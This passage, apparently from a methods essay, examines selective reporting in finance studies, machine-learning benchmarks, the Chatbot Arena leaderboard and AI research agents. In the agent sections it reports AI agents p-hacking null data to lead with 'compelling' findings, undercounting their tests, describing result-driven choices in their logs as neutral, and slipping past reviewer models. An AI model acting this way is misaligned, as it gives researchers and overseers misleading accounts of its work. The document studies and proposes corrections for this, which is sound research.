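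To see how many false findings to expect, they took 293 real outcomes from company accounts and stock-market data and assigned imaginary policies to firms at random. About 15 outcomes were significant even though the policies had no effect. When they added ten real effects, the tests detected all ten along with about 15 false ones, so 60% of the significant results were false. With 20 real effects, the figure was 43%. Both runs had 293 tests and differed only in the share of true hypotheses, which matches the earlier result for searches across different questions.

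Heath and colleagues propose using a stricter significance cutoff as findings from a natural experiment accumulate. They suggest raising it from the usual 1.96 standard errors to 2.5 after five earlier findings and 3.0 after twenty. Of the 114 outcomes tested with takeover laws, 73 were significant in the original papers, and 28 remained so under the stricter cutoffs. For Regulation SHO, 219 of the 434 outcomes were significant, and only about a tenth remained so.

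Some of the results that fail the stricter cutoffs are probably real. These cutoffs limit the risk of even one false positive in the whole family of tests, and in the simulations they missed about a fifth of the true effects. On the other hand, 434 is a minimum, because Heath and colleagues could count only outcomes that somebody had reported. Their count would not include an outcome that a student tried and dropped after finding nothing.

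Papers on the same event also share any chance differences between the groups they compare. If the 1,000 pilot firms happened to be growing slightly faster than the rest, that difference could look like an effect of short selling in separate papers on investment, hiring and patents. Agreement among those papers would then be much weaker evidence than agreement among separate experiments.

### What 324 multiverses can show about reuse

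In *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, Gao and Xiao (2026) used AI agents to apply the multiverse method to this literature. The agents analysed one main claim from each of 324 papers, which between them reused 13 natural experiments. They rebuilt the data and tried to reproduce the main estimate. They then fixed the list of specifications before estimating any alternatives, as in the pair's earlier re-analysis of ten papers. The median paper had 26 choices, of which the agents varied the four to eight they judged most important.

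The agents estimated 62,409 specifications in all. Gao and Xiao counted a specification as supporting a claim if its estimate had the published sign and a p-value below 0.10. Among 304 claims of a positive or negative effect, the average share of supporting specifications was 25% and the median was 15%. For 71 of these claims, no specification supported the claim. On average, 68% of a claim's specifications gave estimates with the published sign, whatever their p-value.

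Part of this weakness comes from the reconstruction. The agents reproduced only 42% of the main estimates. They succeeded for 15 of the 18 claims for which they could find the authors' data or code, but for only 39% of the rest, and their samples often differed in size from the published ones. Average support was 41% for the claims they reproduced and 14% for the others.

Reproduced claims held up in 81% of cases under the authors' own specification, 64% with one choice changed and 47% with three or more changed. Authors seem to report specifications that favour their claims, although changing several choices can also add noise or alter what an estimate measures. *The Road to False Positives* (Black, Desai and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion about studies of Regulation SHO, where the authors' choices gave significant results that other reasonable choices would not.

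Gao and Xiao did not find that claims were less robust in more heavily reused experiments, although one might expect this if reuse produces false findings. Support was 0.2 percentage points higher for every ten additional papers on an experiment, a difference well within chance (p = 0.90). This was a weak test because it compared only 12 experiments.

Even a much stronger test could not rule out selective reporting in the literature, because a chance difference in the data can persist across a whole multiverse. If a researcher tests hundreds of outcomes and publishes on patents because the pilot firms happen to have more of them, every specification in that paper's multiverse will compare the same two groups of firms.

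The previous section's model of shared luck can be used to estimate the size of this problem. If no effect exists and researchers publish a claim because one specification happened to pass 1.96, an average of about 29% of the other specifications would still support the claim with a correlation of 0.5 between specifications, and about 63% with a correlation of 0.8. Readers therefore cannot infer how many of the effects are real from average support of 25%, or 41% for reproduced claims. Low support shows that a claim depends on its authors' choices, which is a separate weakness.

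Comparing papers on the same experiment gives a more suggestive result. For every ten earlier papers, the share of estimates with the published sign was 2.4 percentage points lower (p = 0.013). Support for the claim was also 1.6 points lower, but that could easily be chance (p = 0.14). This may be because researchers test the most plausible effects first and more remote ones later. Support was 65% for claims about an event's direct effects, which only eight papers made, and 26% for claims about effects one step removed. But the decline for later papers remained after Gao and Xiao adjusted for how direct the effect was.

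One would expect this pattern if the share of true hypotheses falls as researchers test more of them with the same experiment. The pattern needs confirmation, because Gao and Xiao compared more than a dozen characteristics on four measures of robustness, and that many comparisons would produce a few small p-values by chance.

### How far can selection inside one dataset go?

A full multiverse does protect readers against a search among analyses of one dataset. Olsson-Collentine and colleagues measured how often such a search would succeed. They used ten projects in which many laboratories had repeated a psychology experiment under one protocol, with the analysis planned in advance. The data covered 211 samples and 14 outcomes, which gave 294 studies. They then varied arbitrary decisions, such as whom to exclude and how to handle missing answers, to find which results the laboratories could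 have obtained without the fixed plan.

Each study typically had thousands of possible results, yet only about 30% of the studies contained even one that was significant in the predicted direction. Most of the projects had found no average effect, so this is roughly how often a thorough search would turn up a significant result when there is little or no effect to find. A single planned test would give one only 2.5% of the time.

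A researcher who can also change datasets is much more likely to get a usable result. If each dataset has a 30% chance of producing one, the chance of getting at least one is 66% with three independent datasets and 83% with five. A complete multiverse would expose many of these results, because readers would see a few significant estimates among thousands of others.

How much any one choice affected the results also varied between laboratories that followed the same protocol, so a multiverse analysis of one sample may not show which choices matter in another.

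### Does selective publication do harm?

Some researchers defend selective publication because nobody could read a full account of every failed idea. In *Why Selective Publication of Statistically Significant Results Can Be Effective* (2013), Joost de Winter and Riender Happee concluded from simulations that selective publishing can bring a scientific community closer to the true size of an effect than publishing everything.

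Marcel van Assen and colleagues replied in *Why Publishing Everything Is More Effective than Selective Publishing of Statistically Significant Results* (2014). They reexamined the same scenario, with a small to medium effect, and found that publishing everything gave the better estimate. Its advantage was larger when there was no effect.

Publishing only significant results can distort the average estimate much more than publishing the same number of studies at random. Suppose researchers run 100 studies, and the true effect equals one standard error in a typical study. About 17 studies will find a significant effect in the right direction. If researchers publish only those, the average published estimate will be about 2.5 times the true effect, or about 1.5 standard errors too high. If they instead publish 17 studies chosen at random, the average will typically be off by about a quarter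 of a standard error.

Selection does less damage when journals also publish results that differ significantly from the current estimate, because a large overestimate is then more likely to be corrected. But this works only if somebody repeats the study and writes up the weaker result, and the TESS researchers seldom wrote up weak results. It also doesn't help with the many outcomes that only one team ever tests.

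Readers' limited attention is a better reason for giving some results less prominence than for leaving them out. A journal can reasonably give more space to a surprising finding than to related tests that failed. But one line in a registry is enough to record that a test took place and what the result was, and it takes up almost none of readers' attention.

### When does exploration become gaming?

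Trying many questions is an ordinary part of research. The hypothetical sleep team did nothing wrong in April, and it could have published the link with absence as the most promising of 16 pairings and invited others to test it. The problem was that it left out the other pairings. Gaming means choosing what to report to make the evidence look stronger than you know it is. The team would be gaming if it searched for a country where the link held and hid the ones where it didn't.

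Outside records seldom show why results went unreported. Many of the TESS researchers lost interest, and researchers never collected data for some of the registered economics trials. The trial researchers who denied having unreported outcomes may have forgotten them, or may not have counted them as outcomes. The antidepressant articles that replaced a failed primary outcome with a successful secondary one look more like gaming, because the companies had specified the primary outcome in advance. Even there, Turner and colleagues could not tell whether the bias came from authors and sponsors not submitting results, journals rejecting them, or both.

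Researchers' motives for leaving out results matter for assigning blame and changing incentives, but they don't affect how likely a false claim is to pass after a given number of tries. A false claim that passes on the fiftieth try is just as false whether the researcher forgot the other 49 tries or hid them.

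## How far can the choice of dataset or metric change a result?

Machine-learning researchers usually support a new method by comparing it with older ones on benchmarks, standard datasets with a fixed scoring method. They choose the benchmarks themselves, often from dozens. A careful team may repeat the comparison with many settings and random seeds (numbers that determine the random parts of training, such as the order of the examples).

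This repetition does not correct for a favourable choice of benchmarks. Suppose a team compares a new method with a standard one on 12 benchmarks. The two are equally good on average, but the new method suits some kinds of data better, so its lead varies between benchmarks with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The team reports only the four benchmarks where the new method does best. On each, it runs ten seeds, six learning rates and three model sizes, and it publishes all 720 results. If the leads follow a bell curve, the reported average lead will be about 2 points. Running 100 seeds instead of ten would make this average more precise but would not move it towards zero.

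The lead in this example is real on the four reported benchmarks, unlike the flukes in the earlier model of shared luck. Repeating the comparison on those benchmarks will show it again, even with newly collected examples of the same kind. The team's mistake is to claim that its method is better in general, and a reader can correct that only by seeing the results on the other eight benchmarks.

### Most forecasting methods can come out near the top

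Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, measured how much freedom this choice gives. They tested 13 methods for forecasting quantities such as monthly tourist numbers. Seven were classical statistical methods and six were neural networks. They used 13 public datasets, although the paper's table lists 14.

They ranked all 13 methods by average percentage error on the full collection of datasets. They then repeated the ranking on smaller sets of datasets, looking for the sets on which each method ranked highest. Studies in this field typically use three to six datasets.

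By choosing three datasets selectively, a researcher could make seven of the 13 methods rank first and 12 rank in the top three. With four datasets, six methods could rank first and ten could rank in the top three. With six datasets, ten could still rank in the top three. Roque and colleagues estimate that using six datasets instead of three lowers the risk of naming the wrong method as best by about 40%.

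Two of the neural networks, Informer and TCN, ranked anywhere from first to last depending on the dataset. A researcher could still present Informer as the best method on five chosen datasets, or TCN as the best on six. The rank of ETS, a classical method, varied much less across datasets, and ETS shared the best median rank.

These percentages describe what a determined researcher could do, not how often anyone does it. A method counts as a possible winner if it comes first in just one of the 715 ways to choose four datasets from 13. A team that fixed its four datasets before running anything would seldom pick that one. On the other hand, Roque and colleagues used only one measure of error. A team that could also choose among three measures would have 2,145 possible tables.

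Selective choice of datasets can make even a useless method look better than the standard one. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018), a paper by the maintainers of a large public collection of datasets, presents a mock method that deletes the first quarter of every time series before comparing it with others. This method beat the standard one on all 20 datasets the paper first presents, but tests on the whole archive confirmed that the deletion was a bad idea. The paper also quotes a real study that used 48 "small-scale" datasets out of the 85 then available. An outsider can't tell whether the researchers chose those 48 before or after seeing results.

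The same doubt applies to research on feature selection, which compares methods for picking the most useful variables for a model. *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation* (2026) reviewed 28 studies and found that they used between two and 19 datasets each. Only four included nci9, a difficult cancer dataset with nine classes. Two of those four appeared more than 20 years ago, and another reported only how long its method took to run. Researchers in the other 24 studies may have tried nci9 and dropped it, or never considered it.

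### Do AI developers choose benchmarks by result?

Companies that release AI models choose which benchmarks to report. In *Balance of Benchmarks*, Lin and Lin (2026) gathered 5,371 of these published scores, covering 354 model versions and 148 benchmarks. This is only 10.3% of the possible scores, so developers have ample room to select.

Many of the gaps have other explanations. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 have no reported scores on MMLU and MATH-500, older tests of knowledge and mathematics. The strongest models now do so well on these tests that the scores barely separate them. Developers may also leave out a benchmark because it is expensive to run or doesn't fit how they want to position the model.

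A second party rarely reports a score that can be compared with the first. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) examined 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark with a public result, and only one party had reported results for 98.2% of them. That party is often someone other than the developer, particularly for safety benchmarks.

Selection is also hard to detect statistically. *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) used results from Papers with Code, a public database of machine-learning papers. Its model estimates a correlation that is positive when researchers tend to report the datasets on which their method did unexpectedly well. In 8 of 13 analyses, the estimate reached its mathematical limit, a sign that the data could not determine it. The other five estimates differed even in sign, with 0.87 for a pair of image datasets and −0.90 for machine translation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*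 (2025) tried to separate benchmarks that developers had optimised for from those they had not. Its method needs one benchmark as a fixed reference point, and that benchmark cannot belong to both groups, so the paper could not measure the effect of optimisation directly.

Lin and Lin found that different benchmarks largely agree on which models are strong and which are weak, which suggests that the choice of benchmark has a limited effect on rankings. They ranked models by their scores on ten benchmarks from an existing index, then compared this order with the models' order on benchmarks they had held back. The average correlation between the two orders was 0.80 in their stricter test, where 1 would mean identical orders, and 0.84 when they used all the eligible benchmarks. Selection matters most when models are close together, because a few favourable benchmarks can then decide which one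 seems to lead. The comparison covers only scores that developers chose to publish.

### Twenty-seven private entries on one leaderboard

A company can also keep the benchmark fixed and choose which of its models to show. Chatbot Arena is a public website where a visitor types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site turns these votes into a score for each model. A model that leads another by 50 points should win about 57% of the votes between them, not counting ties.

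Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, sampled 5,864 contests between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They identified 27 unreleased variants from Meta in the weeks before it launched Llama 4, ten from Google and none from academic laboratories. A company could test all its variants privately and publish only the best score. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

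The best of many scores tends to be too high, because a variant can come top through lucky votes as well as through quality. Singh and colleagues calculate that after 3,000 votes a score has a standard error of about 6.3 points. If a company enters N identical variants, they put the expected excess of the best score at

6.3 × √(2 ln N),

or about 18 points for 50 variants. The formula is an approximation that runs high for numbers of this size. The exact average for the best of 50 draws from a bell curve is 2.25 standard errors, or about 14 points. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, published by the leaderboard's operator, puts the effect at about 11 points for the same numbers of variants and votes. On identical variants, then, the two sides are not far apart.

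Singh and colleagues disagree more with LMArena about variants that differ in quality. In their main simulation, testing 20 such variants raised the best score by about 50 points. A summary box in the paper still gives 100 points for ten variants, which conflicts with the paper's text. LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of quality arbitrarily, and that using the site to find your best model is legitimate.

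A calculation with Singh and colleagues' own model supports part of this objection. If the true scores of 50 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, the best observed score will exceed the variants' average by about 47 points. About 43 of those points reflect a variant that is better at winning votes, and about four are luck. The published score would be nearly right for the published model, but it would still be a poor basis for comparing companies, because a rival that entered a single variant had no others to choose from. When Singh and colleagues simulated such a comparison, the weaker family of models overtook the stronger one.

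They also tried it on the real leaderboard by entering the same Cohere model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. LMArena replied that the margins of error for the identical pair overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company that publishes only the higher score benefits from the noise.

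A model that gets better at winning votes may not improve at anything else. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built to resemble the Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its accuracy on MMLU stayed at about 66%. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the gain might be different on the Arena itself.

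Meta's Llama 4 entry on the Arena leaderboard raised a similar concern. The leaderboard's operator said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The operator then added the publicly available version.

LMArena maintains that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any company could enter several variants if there was capacity. It promised to mark some scores as provisional after a model's release. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, it added a "preliminary" tag on 18 September 2025. Models that were anonymous during testing keep the tag until they receive enough new votes.

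The policy dated 30 April 2026, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets companies test several variants privately, see the results and withdraw a variant early. Fresh votes gradually remove the part of a score that was luck, but readers can't tell from them how many variants the company tried. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every variant's score permanently and to set a public limit on private testing, such as three variants at a time.

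### When two metrics disagree

A metric is the rule that turns a method's output into a score. Two reasonable metrics can rank the same two methods in opposite orders. Suppose a school compares two methods of forecasting how many pupils will be absent and records each forecast's error on five days.

| Method | Error on each day (pupils) | Mean absolute error | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
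| A | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| B | 1, 1, 1, 1, 5 | 1.8 | 2.4 |

Method B has the lower mean absolute error, which is the average size of its errors. Method A has the lower root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared error, so one large miss counts for more than several small ones. A school that can tolerate small misses but not large ones should prefer A. If the developers of B computed both metrics and reported only mean absolute error, B would still appear better even if they added a thousand seeds.

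Averaging over groups is another choice of metric, and it can hide serious damage to one group. In *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026) asked an AI research agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to improve the part of a vegetation model that predicts how much land burns. The main score pooled all regions of the world.

The original model predicted too much fire in several regions that seldom burn. An easy way to raise the score was therefore to lower the predictions, but this makes them worse in boreal forests, the northern forests where large areas do burn. In one run the agent produced two serious candidates:

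| Candidate | Overall score | Change in boreal score |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 0.6774 | −0.086 |
| Gentler | 0.6767 | −0.004 |

The aggressive candidate had the higher overall score but did far more damage in the boreal forests. A separate monitoring program, which used a second AI model as a judge, examined the regional results and chose the gentler candidate instead. Srinivasan and Paragiri argue that the agent should not make this decision, because it is optimizing the overall score, which is misleading.

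Their clearest evidence is this single run, and the difference in overall score is well within noise, so it is fairer to say that the score could not separate the two candidates than that it strongly favoured the worse one. An agent that picks the highest score would still have chosen the aggressive candidate.

Scoring a model by region adds another choice, which is the region to cite. A model scored in many regions will nearly always do worse in some of them by chance, and a critic could pick one of those to reject any candidate. The boreal forests are a defensible test because researchers knew that large fires occur there before the agent produced any results. If researchers named the important regions in advance, readers could see that the choice didn't depend on the results.

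### Which of these tricks would a multiverse expose?

*Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech, Vazquez and colleagues, 2024) lists 44 practices that can make a reported result misleading. It uses "hacking" to mean choosing a shared experimental setting after seeing the results and reporting only the favourable ones. It doesn't estimate how common the practices are. The table sorts nine of them by whether a complete multiverse analysis would reveal them.

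| Practice | What the researcher does | Would a multiverse expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt hacking | Picks the best wording of the instructions | Yes, if it includes other reasonable prompts |
| Golden seed | Keeps the best of many random seeds | Yes, if it includes the other seeds |
| Harness hacking | Picks the most favourable evaluation software | Yes, if it includes other standard software |
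| Metric hacking | Picks the most favourable metric | Yes, if it includes the other metrics |
| Baseline hacking | Compares the method with weak rivals | Only if it includes stronger rivals |
| Benchmark hacking | Reports only the benchmarks it wins | Only if it includes the other benchmarks |
| Subset hacking | Changes the subset of a benchmark until it wins | Only if it includes the full benchmark |
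| Training contamination | Trains the model on the test questions | No, because every specification uses the same model |
| File drawer | Never reports a failed study | No |

Prompts, evaluation software and metrics are the easiest choices for a multiverse analysis to cover, because anyone with the finished model and the test data can vary them. Trying other seeds means retraining the model. Such choices can change a result substantially. Leech and colleagues cite a language model whose MMLU score was about 30% lower with one evaluation program than with others, because of tiny differences in how the programs laid out the questions. They also cite a case in which the best of 10,000 seeds gave a spurious gain of 1.82% on ImageNet, a standard image benchmark.

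Prompts have a similar effect. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tested embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that a computer can compare meanings. Most of the models had reported scores higher than their median score across a range of plausible prompts. This need not be deliberate, since a developer may report the score from the prompt that worked best during development.

Baselines, benchmarks and subsets are harder, because researchers tend to regard them as part of the question. A team that defines its question as how a method performs on four benchmarks can run every seed, prompt and metric on those four and honestly call the result complete. Whether other benchmarks belong in the multiverse depends on the claim. The team can leave out tourism data if it claims only to forecast electricity demand better, but not if it claims to forecast better in general.

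Many benchmarks are public, so if a developer releases its model, anyone with enough computing power can run the tests that the developer left out. Outsiders cannot recover the sleep team's missing outcomes this way. Contamination is harder to find when the developer keeps its training data secret, but a sharp drop in the model's score on a new set of similar questions can reveal it.

Leech and colleagues say full reporting would help with most of these problems in principle, but modern training produces more information than readers can sensibly analyse, and supplements already run to hundreds of pages. They also point out that the file drawer can distort a whole field even if every published paper is flawless. Outsiders can't correct this distortion by re-running public benchmarks, because they have no access to model variants that developers tested but never released.

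## What if the analyst saw the outcomes before listing the specifications?

A team can report every specification on its list and still mislead readers if it already knew the results when it wrote the list. In April, for example, the hypothetical sleep team found the link between late bedtimes and absence, but it didn't write its list until June.

### How a reasonable list can favour a claim

Suppose late bedtimes have no real link with absence. For each of its four decisions, the team considered one more option than it reported. Its analyses in April showed how each option changes the z-score, which must reach 1.96 for significance. A specification with only options marked 0 has a z-score of 1.7, and the other options each add or subtract 0.3.

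| Decision | Options kept | Option left out | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime | Usual bedtime (0), sleep diary (0), parent's report (0) | Weekend bedtime (−0.3) | Pupils don't attend school at weekends |
| Missing answers | Drop incomplete pupils (+0.3), estimate from similar pupils (0) | Fill in the average (−0.3) | It understates how much pupils differ |
| Model | Adjust for age (+0.3), age and sex (+0.3), age, sex and school (0) | Also adjust for family income (−0.3) | Many pupils skipped the income question |
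| Estimator | Logistic regression (+0.3), linear regression (0) | Penalised logistic regression (−0.3) | It is meant for rarer outcomes |

With every option included, there are 4 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 144 specifications, and 55 of them (38%) are significant. Removing the four options in the third column leaves the 36 specifications the team published, and 33 of those (92%) are significant.

A referee could accept all four reasons, but the team looked for faults only in the options that weakened its result. It could have objected just as reasonably to dropping pupils with incomplete records, which biases a study if those pupils miss more school than the others.

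The 144 specifications have an average correlation of about 0.8 in the earlier model of shared luck. If there were no real link, the full list would pass the 80% rule in the predicted direction in about 0.6% of datasets, and the shortened list in about 3%. A joint test doesn't correct for the trimming, because it covers only the shortened list. Gao and Xiao guard against it by fixing their grid before any agent estimates an alternative specification.

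### One analysis is enough

The sleep team ran many analyses in April, but seeing the outcomes first can distort a result even when a researcher runs only one. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, distinguish this from "fishing", where a researcher runs many tests and reports the best. They write a test as T(y; φ), where y is the data and φ is the set of analysis choices. Preregistration fixes φ in advance. In the studies they worry about, the researcher computes a single test, T(y; φ(y)), but would have made other choices if the data had been different.

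Their example is a theory that Democrats do better on maths questions about health care, and Republicans on maths questions about the military. A researcher who finds this pattern only among men can explain that men are more ideological, while one who finds it only among women can suggest that women are more sensitive to context. If there is no effect, a researcher who compares the averages and then runs a single test on the sex with the larger difference will get a false positive about 10% of the time (1 − 0.95²) instead of 5%.

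Gelman and Loken also discuss a published study of men's arm circumference and their views on redistributing wealth. The predicted pattern was not significant among Americans when the researchers used the opinion scale from their Danish study. It became significant after they removed two questions that fitted poorly with the others in the American data. Removing unreliable questions is good practice, but nobody can tell whether the researchers would have done it if the full scale had already given a significant result.

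Gelman and Loken criticise researchers for what they would have done with other data, because a p-value depends on other data that might have arisen. They accept that this criticism is odd, and they do not accuse the researchers of dishonesty. They expect less trouble where effects and samples are large and measurements are precise.

A list of specifications can depend on the data, just as a single analysis can. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) argue that stable results across a hand-picked set of specifications put no limit on the error across all the analyses a researcher might have chosen.

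### Agents asked for a compelling finding

An AI agent, unlike a human researcher, can be restarted with no memory of the data as often as its operator likes. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) used this in *Inference After Coding Agents* to measure how strongly an agent's choice of analysis depends on the results.

They first simulated a randomised trial of an employment programme with 2,000 participants. The trial measured nine outcomes, including earnings and distress, after 6 and 12 months. The programme had no effect on any of them. The agents could choose which outcome, date, participants and control variables to use. In the prompt, they were told that the team needed "one compelling, defensible finding to motivate its next study" and were also asked to discuss the alternatives and the finding's exploratory nature.

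Two agents from OpenAI and two from Anthropic each analysed about 100 such datasets:

| Agent | Reports led by a significant finding | Median number of tests the agent counted | Significant findings the agent corrected for multiple tests | Corrected p-value given in the report's opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 97 of 99 (98%) | 90 | 58% | 7% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88 of 100 (88%) | 312 | 100% | 25% |
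| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74 of 100 (74%) | 342 | 100% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 of 97 (54%) | 378 | 96% | 10% |

*The last three columns cover only the reports led by a significant finding.*

In a related simulation, Gunsilius and colleagues ran Luna's saved programs on new datasets with no effect, and only 4.1% to 5.9% of the results were significant, so the agents' code was not at fault. The problem also occurred with real data. Luna analysed data from three published studies, with a placebo treatment that was either reshuffled among participants or invented, and led with a significant finding in 97% of 102 datasets.

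These rates don't apply to every request, because prompting for something compelling encourages selection. The Anthropic agents were also more candid than Luna. They opened more than half of their significant reports by stating that the finding failed a correction or was consistent with chance, while Luna did so in 1% of its own. But the agents never returned the corrected p-value as their answer.

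### Why the agents' own corrections fail

Corrections such as Bonferroni and its refinement, Holm, are valid when the researcher fixes the family of tests before seeing the data and includes every analysis they might have reported. The agents instead counted the tests they ran, which depended on what they had already seen.

Gunsilius and colleagues show the consequences with data from David Card and Alan Krueger's 1994 study, which compared fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage. They asked the agent for the most statistically compelling finding it could justify. Sol reported a p-value of 0.027, which it corrected to 0.70 after counting 26 tests. When it repeated the task on random subsamples of the restaurants, its count ranged from 6 to 194. In at least a quarter of these repeats, it chose an analysis outside the original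 26.

Correcting for the list of 26 therefore made the finding non-significant, even though the list was too short to guarantee the error rate. Such corrections can also discard real effects. Sol reported the same analysis on each of 49 simulated datasets with a moderate true effect, but it corrected for 18 tests in 40 of them and for none in the other nine. The effect remained significant in 30 datasets under Sol's own corrections, and in 39 when Gunsilius and colleagues instead compared each p-value with the ones Sol had reported for the same analysis on data with no effect.

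### Replaying the agent

The replay correction uses the agent's actual choices instead of its count of tests. It has five steps:

1. The researcher runs the agent on the full data. The agent reports an analysis with a p-value, p, and saves the code.
2. The researcher draws many random subsamples, none of which contains the same restaurant or participant twice.
3. The researcher runs the saved code on each subsample. The subsample counts as favourable if the code gives a p-value no larger than p, and as unfavourable otherwise.
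4. The researcher restarts the agent with the original prompt on subsamples of both kinds. Let a₁ be the share of favourable subsamples on which it chooses the original analysis again, and a₀ the share of unfavourable ones.
5. The researcher computes the corrected p-value:

p·a₁ / [p·a₁ + (1 − p)·a₀]

If there is no effect, a proportion p of all datasets would give a p-value of p or less. The formula gives the proportion with a p-value this small among only the datasets on which the agent would have reported this analysis. If the agent chooses the analysis equally often in both groups, a₁ = a₀ and the p-value stays the same.

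On the minimum-wage data, Luna reported that the increase had raised employment, with p = 0.0252. It chose the same analysis again on 12.6% of favourable subsamples and 7.2% of unfavourable ones. The corrected p-value is 0.0433, or 1.72 times the original. This estimate is uncertain because the number of replays was limited, and its upper bound of 0.052 is just above the 0.05 significance threshold.

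The agents in these replays chose each measure of employment at least twice as often when it gave the most significant result. A reviewer who checked only whether each choice was defensible would have missed this. A stronger model that reviewed the methods passed 98.5% of the analyses, and 99.5% passed after a second model audited its verdicts.

An agent's account of its own motives may not reveal the selection either. In another task, Luna examined whether people in countries with more immigrants support welfare less. It tried six outcomes and described this in its log as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision". It then chose the outcome with the clearest negative estimate. On subsamples, it chose that analysis about two and a half times as often when the result was favourable as when it was not. Correction raised the p-value from 0.012 to 0.030, so the finding remained statistically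 significant.

In the simulated trials with no effect, the correction reduced Luna's rate of significant findings from 98% to 5.1%. It also makes real effects harder to detect. When the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, a test planned in advance detected the effect 79% of the time, compared with 49% for the replay test. For an effect of 9.6 points, the figures were 99% and 88%.

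### What replay leaves uncorrected

The correction assumes that the operator wrote the prompt independently of the data. If the operator reads the first result, rewords the request and runs the agent again, replay can't reproduce the operator's choice to reword it. Replaying the final prompt corrects only for what the agent did after receiving it. Replay also can't correct for the operator's selection if they try an agent on 20 datasets and replay only the most successful run.

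The agent must also repeat the same analysis often enough for its frequency to be measured. Gunsilius and colleagues warn that a prompt such as "find me something interesting" can lead to so many different analyses that any one rarely recurs. Even in their simulated trial, Luna returned to its original analysis on only 0.3% of unfavourable subsamples. After 640 replays per dataset, 19 of 99 original analyses had never reappeared, and the method treated them as not significant.

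The method also assumes that the units in the dataset are independent, which rules out time series, and that the agent selects in much the same way on a small sample as on the full one. The agent must describe its analysis truthfully, because the method uses that description to decide whether two runs match. The method corrects one reported p-value, not a whole specification curve.

### Results learned in training

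A language model's training text may include the published study of a dataset, so the model can have information about the results before it opens the file. For a much-used public survey, that text could include hundreds of papers on which variables are related to which outcomes.

The minimum-wage replays give direct evidence that a model recognised the data. Claude Sonnet 5.5 mentioned Card and Krueger in 18.7% of its sessions, although the prompt did not name them. It still named the two economists in 10.6% of sessions after Gunsilius and colleagues disguised the data by changing variable names, scales, years and proper nouns. Sol never named them, but an agent can recognise a dataset without mentioning it.

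Sonnet's choice of analysis did not depend on the p-value in either version. It nearly always declined to lead with the most compelling result, explaining in one run that "picking the smallest p-value from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence". But it had already taken those looks, so a list of specifications written at that point would not have been blind to the outcomes.

Replay would probably miss an agent that chose the published analysis from memory. The agent could choose it on every subsample, favourable or not, so a₁ and a₀ would be equal and the p-value would not change. But the analysis would come from a paper that used the full dataset, and it may have been chosen for that paper because of its result.

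Models have also memorised data directly. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reproduced many popular datasets word for word. It also examined five papers that tested language models on public datasets, and none had checked for memorisation.

Tests of research agents have found less recall of results. *ReplicationBench* (2025) asks agents to reproduce findings from astrophysics papers. It measured memorisation rates below 9% when models had to guess without tools for running code, but cautions that this is not a strict upper limit. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which asks agents to rediscover published findings, compared tasks of similar difficulty from before and after each model's knowledge cutoff. The agents did not do consistently better on the older tasks, but the samples were small and the cutoff dates approximate.

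*LongDS-Bench* (2026) asked models questions about datasets without supplying the data, and concluded that memorised answers were unlikely to explain the models' scores. It had changed the questions so that the original public analyses would not answer them.

These tests mainly check whether an agent can give correct answers, but a partial memory of the results is enough to bias its choice of specifications. An agent that remembers only that late bedtimes were associated with absence, but not with maths grades, knows enough to choose which outcome to use, even though it would fail a test that asked for the estimate to two decimal places.

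An agent can also learn the published result while it works. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that agents sometimes find the answer on the web during an evaluation. In other cases, the operator supplies it. Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026), in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, gave an agent the data and the original paper for 180 studies and asked it to test the main claim. For 82 of these studies, they also compared its estimates with human re-analyses. The agent's estimates correlated at 0.46 with the published effects and only 0.11 with the human re-analyses.

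The paper may have biased the agent towards the published result, but the gap doesn't prove it. The agent was told to test that paper's claim, while the human analysts may have pursued their own specifications. Removing the methods section barely changed how often the agent recovered the published effect.

### Dated plans, shuffled data and split samples

The best-known protection is preregistration. If researchers register their plan before collecting the data, its date is strong evidence that they did not choose the specifications based on the results. For existing data, the date proves only that the plan existed by then. The sleep team could have registered its 36 specifications in June, before running the final multiverse. That registration would be genuine, but it would not show that the team had seen the link in April.

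An operator can put the full analysis plan in an agent's prompt. Gunsilius and colleagues note that this prevents the agent from selecting an analysis but also removes the flexibility that makes agents useful. The prompt doesn't show whether the operator had already run another agent on the same file.

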